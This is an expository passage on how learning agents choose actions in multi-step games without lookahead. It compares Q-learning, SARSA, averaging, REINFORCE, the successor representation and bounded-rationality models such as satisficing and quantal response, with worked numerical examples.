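# How learned agents without explicit planning choose among actions in multi-step interactions

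## Choosing in a multi-step interaction with and without looking ahead

A multi-step interaction is a sequence of choices in which each action affects what happens afterwards, such as playing chess or setting a shop's prices each week while a competitor does the same. An agent (a person, an animal or a computer program that chooses actions) can look ahead, working out where each available action would lead and picking the one with the best outcome. It can also rely on what it has learned from experience, which may take the form of a habit, a table of numbers recording how well each action has worked, or a neural network that takes a description of the situation and directly produces an action. This second approach takes little computation at the moment of choice and often works well.

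Much of the vocabulary for such agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards rather than examples of correct behaviour. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the standard textbook. The terms for interactions with more than one agent come from game theory.

### Why several steps are harder than one

In a single choice, an agent only needs to know the reward for each option. Over several steps, the reward may arrive long after the action that caused it. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 15, and the loss alone is not enough to identify it. Actions also change which situations come next. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that must decide whether to enter another room in search of rubbish or start back towards its charger. The battery power it uses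 now limits what it can do later. Other agents make the choice harder because they respond to what they see, and their responses may change as they learn.

A *state* is the situation an agent faces at a given step, such as the position on a chessboard or a robot's location and battery level. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent can get these probabilities from a simple lookup table or an extensive search, so two agents may have the same policy but compute it in very different ways.

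The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Researchers often give later rewards less weight, which they call discounting:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, R is the reward at each later step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. In one of Sutton and Barto's mazes, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.95. An agent that takes 14 steps to get there therefore has a return of 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, and a shorter route would give a higher return. An *action value*, or Q-value, is a stored estimate of the return that follows an action in a given state.

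Game theorists usually draw a multi-step interaction as a *game tree*. Each branching point, or node, is one player's turn, each branch is a move, and each end point gives a payoff for every player. In a *repeated game*, the players play the same game, called the stage game, every round, and what a player does in one round may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. A seller who undercuts a rival this week may face a price war next week, even though the same moves earn the same payoffs each week.

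### A small example and its backward solution

*Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2000) uses a single-player game in which the player first chooses between R and L. R ends the game with a payoff of 2. L leads to a second choice between a, which has a payoff of 10, and b, which has a payoff of −10.

A planner solves this game by working backward. At the second choice, the player would take action a because 10 is better than −10, so reaching that choice is worth 10. At the first choice, the planner compares this 10 with 2 and takes L.

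The same procedure, called backward induction or Zermelo's algorithm, works for any finite game in which the players take turns and see everything that has happened. It starts with the last choices, assumes that whoever moves there takes the option best for them, records the result at that node, and works back to the start. This solves chess in principle, but *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) points out that chess and Go have far too many positions for anyone to run the procedure, and that it does little to explain how real players behave in such games.

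The backward solution also assumes that the player will take a at the second step. If the player will take a with probability p, then L is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, on average. This exceeds 2, the value of R, only when p is above 0.6. A player who will choose at random at the second step should take R, because L is then worth 0. We therefore can't tell whether the first move is a mistake without knowing how the player will make the second.

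A player who does not look ahead can choose using one number for each of the four moves. Jehiel and Samet call this set of numbers a *valuation*. The player must know which moves are available on her turn, but not the tree, the payoffs or even how many other players there are. She compares the numbers for L and R and picks the move with the higher one. How good her choice is depends on how she got the numbers. Suppose she once played L, followed it with b, and recorded −10 for L. She will now choose R and get 2, although she could still get 10. Whether she ever gets 10 depends on how she revises her numbers and whether she sometimes tries a move that looks bad.

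### Turning stored values into a choice

The simplest way of using stored values is *greedy choice*: the agent takes the action with the highest value in the current state, and breaks ties at random. Writing s for the state and x for an action,

chosen action = the x that maximises Q(s, x).

Under *epsilon-greedy choice* the agent does this most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the available actions, including the greedy one. If there are n actions and no ties,

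P(greedy action) = 1 − ε + ε/n, and P(each other action) = ε/n.

Jehiel and Samet use the same rule under another name, with δ in place of ε.

*Softmax choice*, which economists call logit choice, makes the probabilities depend on the size of the values:

P(x) = exp(λQ(s, x)) / Σ exp(λQ(s, y)),

where the sum runs over every action y available in s. The *precision* λ (lambda) sets how sharply the agent favours higher values. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit its behaviour approaches greedy choice. Many models of bounded rationality (the study of decision makers with limited information, foresight or computing ability) use this formula to describe choices that are noisy but still respond to payoffs.

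For a numerical case, suppose that a player of the example game has gone L twenty times, following it with a thirteen times and with b seven times. If she stores averages, her value for L is (130 − 70)/20 = 3. Her value for R is 2, and her values for a and b are 10 and −10. The rules then give these probabilities:

| Rule | Probability of L at the first choice | Probability of a at the second choice |
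|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |

Epsilon-greedy choice produces large errors as often as small ones. The player takes b, giving up 20 points, as often as she passes over L, which she estimates is only 1 point better than R. With softmax choice, larger errors are rarer. An observer can therefore learn something about an agent's choice rule from how often it makes each kind of mistake, even when the agent usually takes the best action.

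Random actions help an agent while it is still learning. Sutton and Barto compared greedy choice with epsilon-greedy choice, at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among ten options with noisy rewards. The greedy learner found the best option in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of the best option gave low rewards and it never tried that option again. It earned about 1 per step, compared with a best possible reward of about 1.55. The epsilon-greedy learners did better in the long run, though the learner with ε = 0.1 never took the best option more than 91% of the time because it kept exploring even when it had nothing left to learn.

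### What "without planning" can mean

Authors use the word "planning" in several ways. Sutton and Barto use it for any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy, where a model is anything that lets the agent predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. They distinguish background planning, which improves stored values ahead of time, from decision-time planning, which begins when the agent encounters a state and ends when it chooses an action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction. The decision-time sense is the relevant one for how an agent chooses, so here *planning* means choosing by predicting, at the moment of choice, the consequences of possible action sequences.

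Even with that definition, "without planning" can describe a learning method, a single choice, or the contents of a trained system, and it can be true of one but not the others.

In *model-free* learning, an agent learns from the rewards it experiences, without learning or using a model of how its actions change the world. The term describes how the agent is trained. In the textbook case, the trained agent chooses actions using cached values, which require little computation at that point, as *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains.

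An agent can learn with the help of a model and still choose without lookahead, because lookahead concerns only what happens at the moment of decision. Sutton and Barto's Dyna-Q agents, for example, each keep a table of action values for a maze and a record of where each action has led, which serves as a model. After every real step, the agent replays a number of remembered steps from this record and uses them to improve the table. With no replay, the agent needed about 25 runs through the maze to reach near-optimal performance; with 5 replayed steps it needed about five runs, and with 50 only three. But all of these agents choose a move in the same way, without consulting the record. They look up the values of the four possible moves and, apart from an occasional random move, take the one with the highest value.

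Some agents fall near the boundary between choosing with and without looking ahead. They store values for states instead of actions, and use a model to predict which state each action leads to before comparing those states' values. Sutton and Barto count this as decision-time planning, but as an almost degenerate case, since the agent looks only one step ahead. Programs such as MuZero look much further, searching through many possible continuations in a learned model before each move.

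Whether a trained system plans depends on how it works internally, not on whether its training method is called model-free. A large network may learn to predict and compare future actions because doing so earns reward, even though nobody built in a model or a search procedure. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, report this in a network trained by a model-free method on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their test for planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence, but it does not require a separate, explicit model.

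### Why the description matters

An agent that plans and one that compares stored values may behave identically until conditions change. Sutton and Barto describe a rat in a maze with two successive left-or-right turns and four boxes at the end. Going left first leads to boxes worth 0 and 4, and going right first leads to boxes worth 2 and 3. After enough training, the rat goes left and then right to the box worth 4, whether it plans or compares stored values.

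If an experimenter then puts the rat directly into the best box, it finds that the reward there has dropped to 1. A rat that plans can combine this with its knowledge of the maze, and on the next run it turns right twice and gets 3. A rat that relies on stored values for each turn still goes left, because being placed in the box did not change those values. It must run the maze again, possibly many times, before they reflect the lower reward. Since both rats made the same choices on every earlier run, an observer who mistook one for the other would first make a wrong prediction on this run.

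In a 1982 study that Sutton and Barto recount, Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, giving one group 100 rewarded presses and another 500. He then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea, and gave the rats the lever again, this time without pellets. The rats with less training pressed far less than before, while those with more training pressed about as much or more. The usual interpretation is that the first group acted on knowledge of the outcome and the second out of habit, although some psychologists dispute that the first group used such knowledge. If the interpretation is right, the same animal can move from one decision rule to the other with practice, so a description that fits early in training may fail later.

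### Kinds of evidence

Theory shows what follows if agents use a given rule. For example, Jehiel and Samet prove where play settles when every player compares average payoffs and occasionally explores, but their proof isn't evidence that anyone plays this way. In laboratory experiments with people, researchers control the payoffs and what participants see, and can check which rule best fits the recorded choices. The main weakness of these experiments, as in the maze, is that different rules often predict the same behaviour until conditions change.

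In simulations of learning algorithms, researchers know the rule exactly because they wrote it, but the agents in actual use may not resemble the simulated ones. Market data come from actual use, but they usually include prices and not the code that set them. Behavioural tests of language models (networks trained to produce text) let researchers vary payoffs and wording over many games, but a model's moves and written explanations don't establish what computation produced them. To study that computation, researchers look for activity inside a trained network that corresponds to future actions, alter it, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. This is the most direct test of whether a system plans, but its results apply only to the network and tasks studied.

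## Theory of how stored values and learned policies stand in for planning

A player who compares stored numbers can choose well at the first step of the example game if her number for L already reflects what usually follows L. Learning rules produce that number in different ways, and these differences determine which mistakes she makes.

### Recording the last payoff

The simplest rule that Jehiel and Samet study is *memoryless revision*. After each round, the player sets the value of every move she made in that round to the payoff she received and leaves all other values unchanged. In the next round, she chooses greedily.

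This is enough in games where a player either wins (1) or loses (0). Jehiel and Samet's first theorem concerns a player who has a strategy that wins whatever the others do. If none of her starting values is negative, then with probability 1 she wins every round from some point on, however the others play.

To see why, suppose that R wins outright, while L lets an opponent choose between a, which makes the learner win, and b, which makes her lose. Both moves start with a value of 0. If she tries R, its value becomes 1 and she plays it forever. If she tries L and wins, she keeps playing L until the opponent chooses b. The value of L then returns to 0 and she picks at random again, with a one-half chance of choosing R, so she can't keep losing without eventually trying R. But if the opponent always chooses a, she may play L forever, so the theorem guarantees that she wins but not that she finds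 the safe move. The starting values matter because a losing move gets the value 0. If R had started at −1, she would have preferred L even after losing with it every time.

With more than two payoffs, the rule can fail. In the example game, R pays 2, and L leads to a choice between a (10) and b (−10). Suppose all four values start at 0. With probability one half, the player begins with R, records 2 and never tries L. With probability one quarter, she begins with L and b, and records −10 for both. She then tries R, gets 2, and keeps choosing R because its value is now 2 and L's is −10. She earns 10 in every round only in the remaining quarter of cases, when she begins with L and a.

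Higher starting values make her try more moves, but they don't help here. If all four values start at 20, every untried move looks better than any payoff in the game, so she always follows L with b at some point. She then records −10 for L and settles on R.

Memoryless revision gives L the −10 that b produced. After that round, the player correctly values b below a at the second choice. If she played L again, she would choose a and earn 10, but her value for L is still −10.

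Jehiel and Samet's second theorem shows that play eventually follows the same path in every round if every player uses memoryless revision and no player gets the same payoff at two different end points. For any path in the tree, some starting values make play settle on it, so stable behaviour does not show that the players have found good moves.

Occasional random moves take the player both out of the valuation (−10, 2) and back into it. Jehiel and Samet suppose that she already has the right values for a and b, and at each choice takes the lower-valued move with small probability d. When her value for L is 10, it falls to −10 if she plays L and then b by mistake, which has probability (1 − d)d. When her value for L is −10, it returns to 10 if she plays L by mistake and then a, which has probability d(1 − d). These probabilities are equal, so in the long run she spends half of all rounds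 with each valuation, earning 10 about half the time and 2 the other half.

Exploring less often barely changes this. At d = 0.05, each spell with one valuation lasts about 21 rounds, and the player earns 5.5 per round on average. At d = 0.01, each spell lasts about 101 rounds, and she earns 5.9. A player who made the same rare mistakes but always intended to play L would earn 8.65 at d = 0.05 and 9.72 at d = 0.01.

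### Averaging payoffs

*Averaging revision* gives each move the average payoff over all the rounds in which the player made it. If she has now made a move n times, she can update its value v without remembering the earlier payoffs one by one:

v ← v + (payoff − v)/n

A single accident then has little effect on a long record. If L has yielded 10 in 99 rounds and −10 in the next, its value is 9.8, and the player still prefers it to R.

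Jehiel and Samet's third theorem sets a lower limit on the long-run average payoff of a player who averages and occasionally explores. The limit is close to her *maxmin payoff*, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do, and it gets as close as we like if she explores rarely enough. In the example game there are no other players, so the maxmin payoff is 10. With opponents, it may be well below what she could get by predicting their habits, and a player who is the only learner is not guaranteed more.

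The fourth theorem covers games in which every player learns in this way. It assumes that the game has only one *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' strategies at every node, including nodes that play never reaches. Backward induction finds this equilibrium. If the players explore rarely enough, then with probability 1 there is a time after which every player takes the equilibrium move at every node, except when exploring.

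The proof works up from the bottom of the tree. At the last choices, a move's average payoff is just its payoff, so the player learns to favour the best move. Once those choices have settled, the payoffs that follow each move one level up are nearly constant, and the averages for those moves approach them. Exploration ensures that play keeps reaching every node, so the same argument applies at each higher level. The players come to favour the moves that backward induction would select, although none of them has carried it out or seen the whole tree.

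The theorem gives no time limit, and the wait can be long because the averages include results from before the player learned to choose well. Suppose that the player of the example game followed L with b in her first 20 attempts, and from then on takes b only 5% of the time. L now yields 9 on average, but its stored value is still −10. She needs about 35 more plays of L to raise that value above 2. If she plays L only when exploring, in 5% of rounds, this takes about 700 rounds.

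Pak (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games*, objects to the constant rate of exploration. He argues that it is odd for a player to experiment or slip as often in her millionth game as in her first. The rate is also hard to set, since a low one makes it difficult to escape early mistakes and a high one keeps reducing the player's payoff indefinitely.

In Pak's own model, players always take the move with the highest value, but they form their values with some error. The error in a move's value shrinks as the player makes that move more often, and not otherwise. Rarely made moves therefore keep uncertain values and sometimes have the highest one, so each player tries every move infinitely often without deliberately exploring. Pak also requires that if a move almost always leads to a particular payoff, its value approaches that payoff. Under these conditions, the probability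 that play follows a subgame-perfect path tends to 1, provided that whenever one player is indifferent between two end points, all players are.

Averaging with a shrinking error meets the conditions, and so does a much cruder rule that Pak calls simple recollection. The player values a move by recalling one of its past payoffs at random. With probability 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times she has made the move, her memory fails and she uses a random number instead. This gets her out of the trap in the example game because, after one bad experience with L, she has an even chance of valuing L at a random number the next time, and that number may be above 2.

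Pak compared these rules in simulations of 1,000 random three-player games, each with eight end points. Simple recollection did worse than epsilon-greedy averaging at first but overtook it before the 400th play. Among the epsilon-greedy learners, ε = 0.01 did worse than ε = 0.1 throughout the 2,000 plays, although it would eventually do better. Learners that averaged without exploring started well and then got stuck on poor moves. The game trees were very small, so the learning speeds are weak evidence about larger games.

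### Passing values back one step at a time

Jehiel and Samet's player waits for the end of the round and gives the final payoff to every move she made. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, updates a move's value as soon as the agent sees the next state. It does this by *bootstrapping*, or moving one stored estimate towards a reward plus another stored estimate. After taking action x in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent computes

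Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, y) − Q(s, x)],

where the maximum is over all actions y available in s′. The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the return and the old one.

SARSA takes its name from the sequence of state, action, reward, state, action that it uses. The agent first chooses its next action, x′, and then computes

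Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α[r + γQ(s′, x′) − Q(s, x)].

The Q-learning and SARSA updates differ only in the value they take from the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the action with the highest estimated value there, whether or not the agent takes it, while SARSA uses the value of the action the agent does take. Researchers call Q-learning *off-policy*, because it can learn about one policy while following another, and SARSA *on-policy*.

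Suppose that in the example game γ = 1, α = 0.5 and all values start at 0. The move L has no immediate reward. If the player begins with L and b, Q-learning leaves L at 0, because both actions at the second choice still have the value 0, and then lowers b to −5. If she next plays L and a, L stays at 0, because the better of the two values is still 0, and a rises to 5. In a third round with L, the best value at the second choice is 5, so L rises to 2.5. Q-learning avoids the valuation (−10, 2) because the bad result from b lowers the value of b but not the value of L. It still needs exploration, because a greedy player who happens to begin with R gives it a positive value and never tries L.

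### Allowing for one's own mistakes

Suppose the player has learned which move is better at the second choice but still takes the wrong one with a fixed probability d. Under Q-learning, L's value approaches 10, the value of the best continuation, regardless of d. Under SARSA, it approaches 10 − 20d, the average value over the moves she actually makes. A planner who expected the same mistakes would also value L at 10 − 20d.

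Averaging revision gives L the same value, because the average includes the rounds in which she slipped. R is worth 2 under every rule, so the preferred first move changes at d = 0.4.

| Probability of the wrong final move | Value of L under Q-learning | Value of L under SARSA or averaging | What L really earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
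| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At d = 0.5, a Q-learner still prefers L and gets a reward of 0, although R would have given it 2. Its Q-value for L is correct for an agent that makes no later mistakes, but this agent makes them.

An error rate of 0.4 is very high. With two actions, epsilon-greedy choice takes the wrong one with probability ε/2, so the error rate exceeds 0.4 only if ε exceeds 0.8. But the threshold depends on how much reward a mistake loses. If the reward for b were −1,000, L would be the worse choice once d exceeded about 0.008, which it would even for an agent with ε = 0.02, whose error rate is 0.01.

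In a standard textbook example with the same structure, an agent walks across a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 if it steps over the edge. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so the agent's random moves sometimes take it over. SARSA finds a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an even smaller example, with three states and two actions. With no exploration, the better action in one of the states is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, these values become 58.6 and 58.8, and the order reverses because the first action leads to a state where a random choice can be damaging. The gaps here are tiny, but Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues note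 that they can be larger in other problems.

The choice between Q-learning and SARSA depends on whether the agent will keep making mistakes. If an engineer plans to switch off exploration after training, Q-learning estimates the values that will apply afterwards. If the agent will always make occasional mistakes, or has to earn reward while it learns, SARSA's values better predict the reward it will receive. Singh and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that choose by rank, taking the highest-valued action with one fixed probability, the next highest with another, and so on. Epsilon-greedy choice is one example. For these agents, SARSA finds the best policy possible given those fixed probabilities, and Q-learning in general does not.

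The two rules eventually agree if exploration gradually falls to zero. Singh and colleagues show that SARSA then reaches the optimal policy too, as long as the agent still tries every action infinitely often. One way to do this is to set ε in each state to c/n, where n is the number of visits to that state so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the example game, d then shrinks towards 0 and 10 − 20d rises towards 10.

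Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of the best action, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often the one with the luckiest samples. In another textbook example, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a state with many actions whose rewards vary widely but average −0.1. Some of those actions look good by chance, so Q-learning at first strongly favours going there. *Double Q-learning* nearly removes the problem by keeping two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one set to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value.

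### When Q-learning finds the best policy

Q-learning has a convergence guarantee: its values approach the true optimal values with probability 1. The guarantee applies to a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a separate table entry for each pair. It also requires rewards with bounded variance and, in the usual version, a discount factor below 1. The course notes *Q-Learning* set out two further conditions. The agent must keep visiting every state–action pair, infinitely often in the limit, and the step sizes for each pair must satisfy

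Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞.

The first condition means that the steps are large enough in total to correct any starting value. The second means that they shrink fast enough for random variation in the rewards to average out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit, which is the one used in averaging revision, satisfies both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the values keep fluctuating if rewards are random. A step size of 1/n² fails the first, so learning may stop before the values are right.

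Errors in the estimates used for bootstrapping shrink over time because of the discount factor. Suppose every entry in the table is within 10 of its true value and γ is 0.9. The reward in an update is observed, so only the discounted value of the next state can be wrong, and on average the update's target is off by at most 9. As the agent keeps updating every state-action pair, the largest error shrinks towards 0.

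The learning guarantee does not require the agent to choose well while it learns. An agent that acts at random can learn the optimal values and still collect poor rewards until it uses those values to choose its actions. The guarantee also does not apply to most large systems. Jehiel and Samet note that almost every chess position beyond the opening has occurred only once in recorded games, so a player who stored a separate value for each would almost never get to use one. Practical systems must generalise between similar situations, usually with a neural network, in which updating the value for one situation also changes the values for others. The proof for tables does not cover this, and Q-learning with a network can become unstable.

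### Learning the policy itself

An agent can also learn action probabilities without storing action values. In a *policy-gradient* method, the policy has adjustable parameters, written θ (theta), and after each run the agent changes them in the direction that raises its expected return. The parameters may be the weights of a neural network that takes in the state and produces a probability for each action. The agent then samples an action according to these probabilities.

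REINFORCE, the classic method of this kind, waits until the end of a run and then updates the parameters for each action taken:

θ ← θ + αG ∇ ln π(x | s, θ)

Here π(x | s, θ) is the probability of the action x that the agent took in state s, and G is the return that followed. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that most increases the logarithm of that probability. The action becomes more likely after a high return and less likely after a negative one. Because the logarithm's gradient divides by the action's probability, rare actions get larger changes, which makes up for how seldom the agent takes them.

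In a small game, the parameters can be one *preference* h for each move, which softmax turns into probabilities. The update adds αG(1 − π(x)) to the preference for the move taken, x, and subtracts αGπ(y) from the preference for each alternative y. Suppose that every preference in the example game is 0, α is 0.1, and the player plays L and then b, for a return of −10. The preference for L falls to −0.5 and that for R rises to 0.5, so the probability of L drops from 0.5 to 0.27. At the second choice, the probability of a rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

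Under REINFORCE, L becomes less likely when the player mistakenly chooses b, as it does under memoryless revision. But its probability stays above 0, so the player still tries it and can correct the effect of one unlucky round. At the start, when she picks between a and b at random, L earns 0 on average and R earns 2, so the average update moves her towards R. Once the probability of a passes 0.6, the average update moves her towards L. REINFORCE's updates therefore depend on the mistakes the player is currently making, as do those of SARSA and averaging. If she starts with a strong habit of choosing b, L may become rare before she has learned to choose a. She then seldom reaches the second choice, so she learns more slowly there.

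A practical difficulty is that returns vary a lot from run to run. In the example game, every play of R returns 2, so REINFORCE strengthens R each time, even though L followed by a is much better. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the average return from that state, from G. With a baseline of 6, a play of R gives 2 − 6 = −4, which weakens R. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but it makes them vary less and usually speeds up learning. Many systems learn state values for this purpose, so a system may store values that help train its policy but play no part in its choices.

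The value of L is an estimate of return, so it has a correct figure, whereas the preference for L can keep growing for as long as L does better than R, until the player takes L almost every time. Policy-gradient methods can also learn a mixture of actions when that is best. In one textbook example, a corridor has three squares that look identical to the agent, and the actions "left" and "right" have swapped effects in the middle square. The agent loses 1 point per step. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 must favour the same action in every square, and needs about 44 steps on average if it favours right and 82 if it favours left. An agent that goes right with probability 0.59 needs fewer than 12 on average, and REINFORCE can approach this policy.

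The trained policy summarizes past returns, as a Q-learner's table does. REINFORCE has a weaker guarantee than tabular Q-learning. With suitably shrinking step sizes, it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, but a very different policy may be better.

### When the rewards change

Stored values and trained policies go out of date when a payoff changes, and how long they take to catch up depends on the learning rule.

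Suppose the player has earned 10 by playing L and then a in each of the last 100 rounds, her stored values are accurate, and she no longer explores. The payoff for a now drops to 1, which makes R, at 2, the better first move. She keeps playing L and a until her stored value for L falls below 2.

| How she chooses | Rounds at the lower payoff before she prefers R |
|---|---|
| Planning, with the new payoff known | 0 |
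| Memoryless revision | 1 |
| Q-learning or SARSA, α = 0.1 | 37 |
| Averaging, after 100 rounds at 10 | just over 800 |
| Averaging, after 1,000 rounds at 10 | just over 8,000 |

Under Q-learning, the value of *a* drops below 2 after 21 rounds, but the value of *L* lags behind because it moves towards a number that is still falling. Averaging is slowest because it weights old and new payoffs equally. Memoryless revision, which did badly when the payoffs were fixed, adapts at once.

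The convergence conditions conflict with the need to adapt, because they require step sizes that shrink towards 0, and an agent with tiny steps hardly responds to a change. Singh and colleagues acknowledge, in their result for agents that never stop exploring, that in the limit such an agent keeps trying actions but can't learn anything new from them. Engineers often keep the step size constant so that the agent can still adapt, and accept some fluctuation in the values.

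It is harder for an agent to notice that an action it rarely takes has improved than that its usual action has got worse. If the reward for R rises from 2 to 20 while L still earns 10, a greedy player who keeps choosing L never finds out. A Q-learning player with α = 0.1 and a 5% chance of trying R in each round needs six tries, or about 120 rounds, before her stored value for R passes 10. A REINFORCE policy that gives R a probability of 0.001 would try it about once in 1,000 rounds.

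The player may also learn about a change without passing through the first choice, like the rat placed straight into the best box. Suppose she starts at the second choice, takes a and gets 1. Her value for L stays at 10. Under Q-learning, that value begins to fall the next time she plays L, as soon as she reaches the second choice and before she gets any payoff. In a longer chain of choices, these updates carry the change back only one step per run. Dyna-Q agents also replay remembered steps, which can spread the change further without new experience.

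A planner with an outdated model that still lists a reward of 10 at *a* will also choose *L*, and will discover the error only by going to *a* or through some other observation. But once it corrects that entry, all its choices that depend on *a* will reflect the new reward.

### The successor representation

Between storing values and planning, there is a method that stores where actions lead and keeps the rewards separate. The *successor representation* is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state after taking a given action, if it then behaves as usual. Visits further in the future count for less, as with discounted rewards. Writing M(s, x, s′) for the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking x in s, and w(s′) for the reward on entering s′, the action value is

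Q(s, x) = Σ M(s, x, s′) w(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. The agent can learn M with an update much like SARSA's, in which a visit to a state takes the place of a reward. It learns w by recording what it receives in each state.

In the example game, the entry for L holds a probability of 1 − d for the end point after a and d for the end point after b. The entry for R holds a probability of 1 for its own end point. With rewards of 10, −10 and 2 at these three end points, L is worth 10 − 20d, the same as under SARSA.

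The difference appears when a reward changes. If the player finds out that a now gives a reward of 1, she changes one number in w. At her next first choice, with d = 0.05, the value of L is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and she picks R without playing L again. She reaches this choice by multiplying stored visit frequencies by rewards and adding the results, without working through any sequence of actions.

But those frequencies describe her old habits. Suppose the payoffs of a and b swap, so that a is worth −10 and b is worth 10, and she learns both. A planner would still play L, because L followed by b is worth 10. In her successor representation, a still follows L 95% of the time, which puts L at −9, so she plays R and gets 2. At the second choice she would pick b, because the new payoffs are only one step away, but her entry for L doesn't reflect that change. The entry also goes out of date if L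 starts leading somewhere else. In both cases she has to play L again, probably many times, before the stored frequencies match what now follows it.

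## Theory of bounded rationality and its match with learning rules

A learning rule specifies how an agent gets the numbers it uses to choose actions. Models of bounded rationality describe how a limited player compares her options and which part of the future she considers. Many of them leave out how she acquired her knowledge. Economists and psychologists built these models to describe people, but several share formulas with the learning rules that engineers use. Some of these matches are exact, and others hold only under conditions that real learners often don't meet.

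### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely search for the best option, because they lack the information and the time. Instead they *satisfice*: they examine options one at a time and take the first whose payoff reaches an *aspiration level*, the amount they regard as good enough. Writing H for this level, the rule is

choose the first x examined with payoff(x) ≥ H.

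A satisficing player compares each option only with H, not with the other options, so the order in which she examines them can matter as much as their payoffs. She only needs to forecast the payoff of the option she is examining.

If she can learn a payoff only by trying the action, she can use *win-stay, lose-shift*. She repeats her last action if it earned at least H and switches if it earned less, which makes sense when the next round will resemble the last one. In the example game she has three plans: R, which earns 2; L then a, which earns 10; and L then b, which earns −10. If H is 5, she keeps switching until she tries L then a, and stays with it. If H is 1, she stays with R when she tries it before L then a. If H is 12, no plan earns enough, so she never stops switching.

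In *aspiration learning*, H also moves towards the payoffs she receives:

H ← H + η(payoff − H),

where η, between 0 and 1, sets the speed. Suppose H starts at 12. If η is 0.5, a single play of L and b takes H down to 1, and if she tries R next she will settle for it. With a small η, H sinks slowly, and she is likely to reach L and a while she still regards 2 as too little. The aspiration level works much like the baseline in REINFORCE, since payoffs above it favour repeating the action and payoffs below it favour a change.

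Win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation in the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, where each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players use the rule with H = 2 and one defects by mistake. She gets 5 and keeps defecting, while her partner gets 0 and shifts to defection. Both then get 1, so both shift back to cooperation. But against someone who always defects, a player using the rule alternates between the two actions and averages 0.5 per round, half of what she would get by always defecting.

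### Noisy choice with correct expectations

Under *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), a player compares the expected payoffs of all her actions, but she chooses with some noise. In the logit version, player i takes action x with probability

Pᵢ(x) = exp(λuᵢ(x)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(y)),

where uᵢ(x) is the average payoff of x given how the other players actually choose, and the sum runs over all her actions y. The others choose by the same formula, so everyone's probabilities must fit together. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the concept and proved that such an equilibrium always exists. As the noise vanishes, logit QRE approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing her strategy alone.

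In a QRE, each player responds to the others' errors, so it differs from a Nash equilibrium with random error added. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a game in which the first player wins 2 from the second if both choose their first action, wins 1 if both choose their second, and loses 1 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, both take their first action with probability 0.4. In the QRE at a precision of 1, these probabilities are 0.489 for the first player and 0.391 for the second. The second player has a clear reason to avoid her first action, which makes the first player's two actions almost equally good, so the first player chooses each about half the time. At a precision of 20, the probabilities are 0.404 and 0.396.

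Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss the objection that QRE can fit any behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok made this argument in 2008 about the most general form of the model, in which players add a random error to each payoff and the errors need only average zero. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 2. If the error on the worse action is +2 in 90% of cases and −18 in the rest, it averages zero, yet the player takes the worse action 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that practical applications use independent errors with the same distribution for every action. With two actions, the player then takes the better one at least half the time. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the logit model, which has errors of this kind, but the model's predictions depend on that assumption.

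### Quantal response in a game tree

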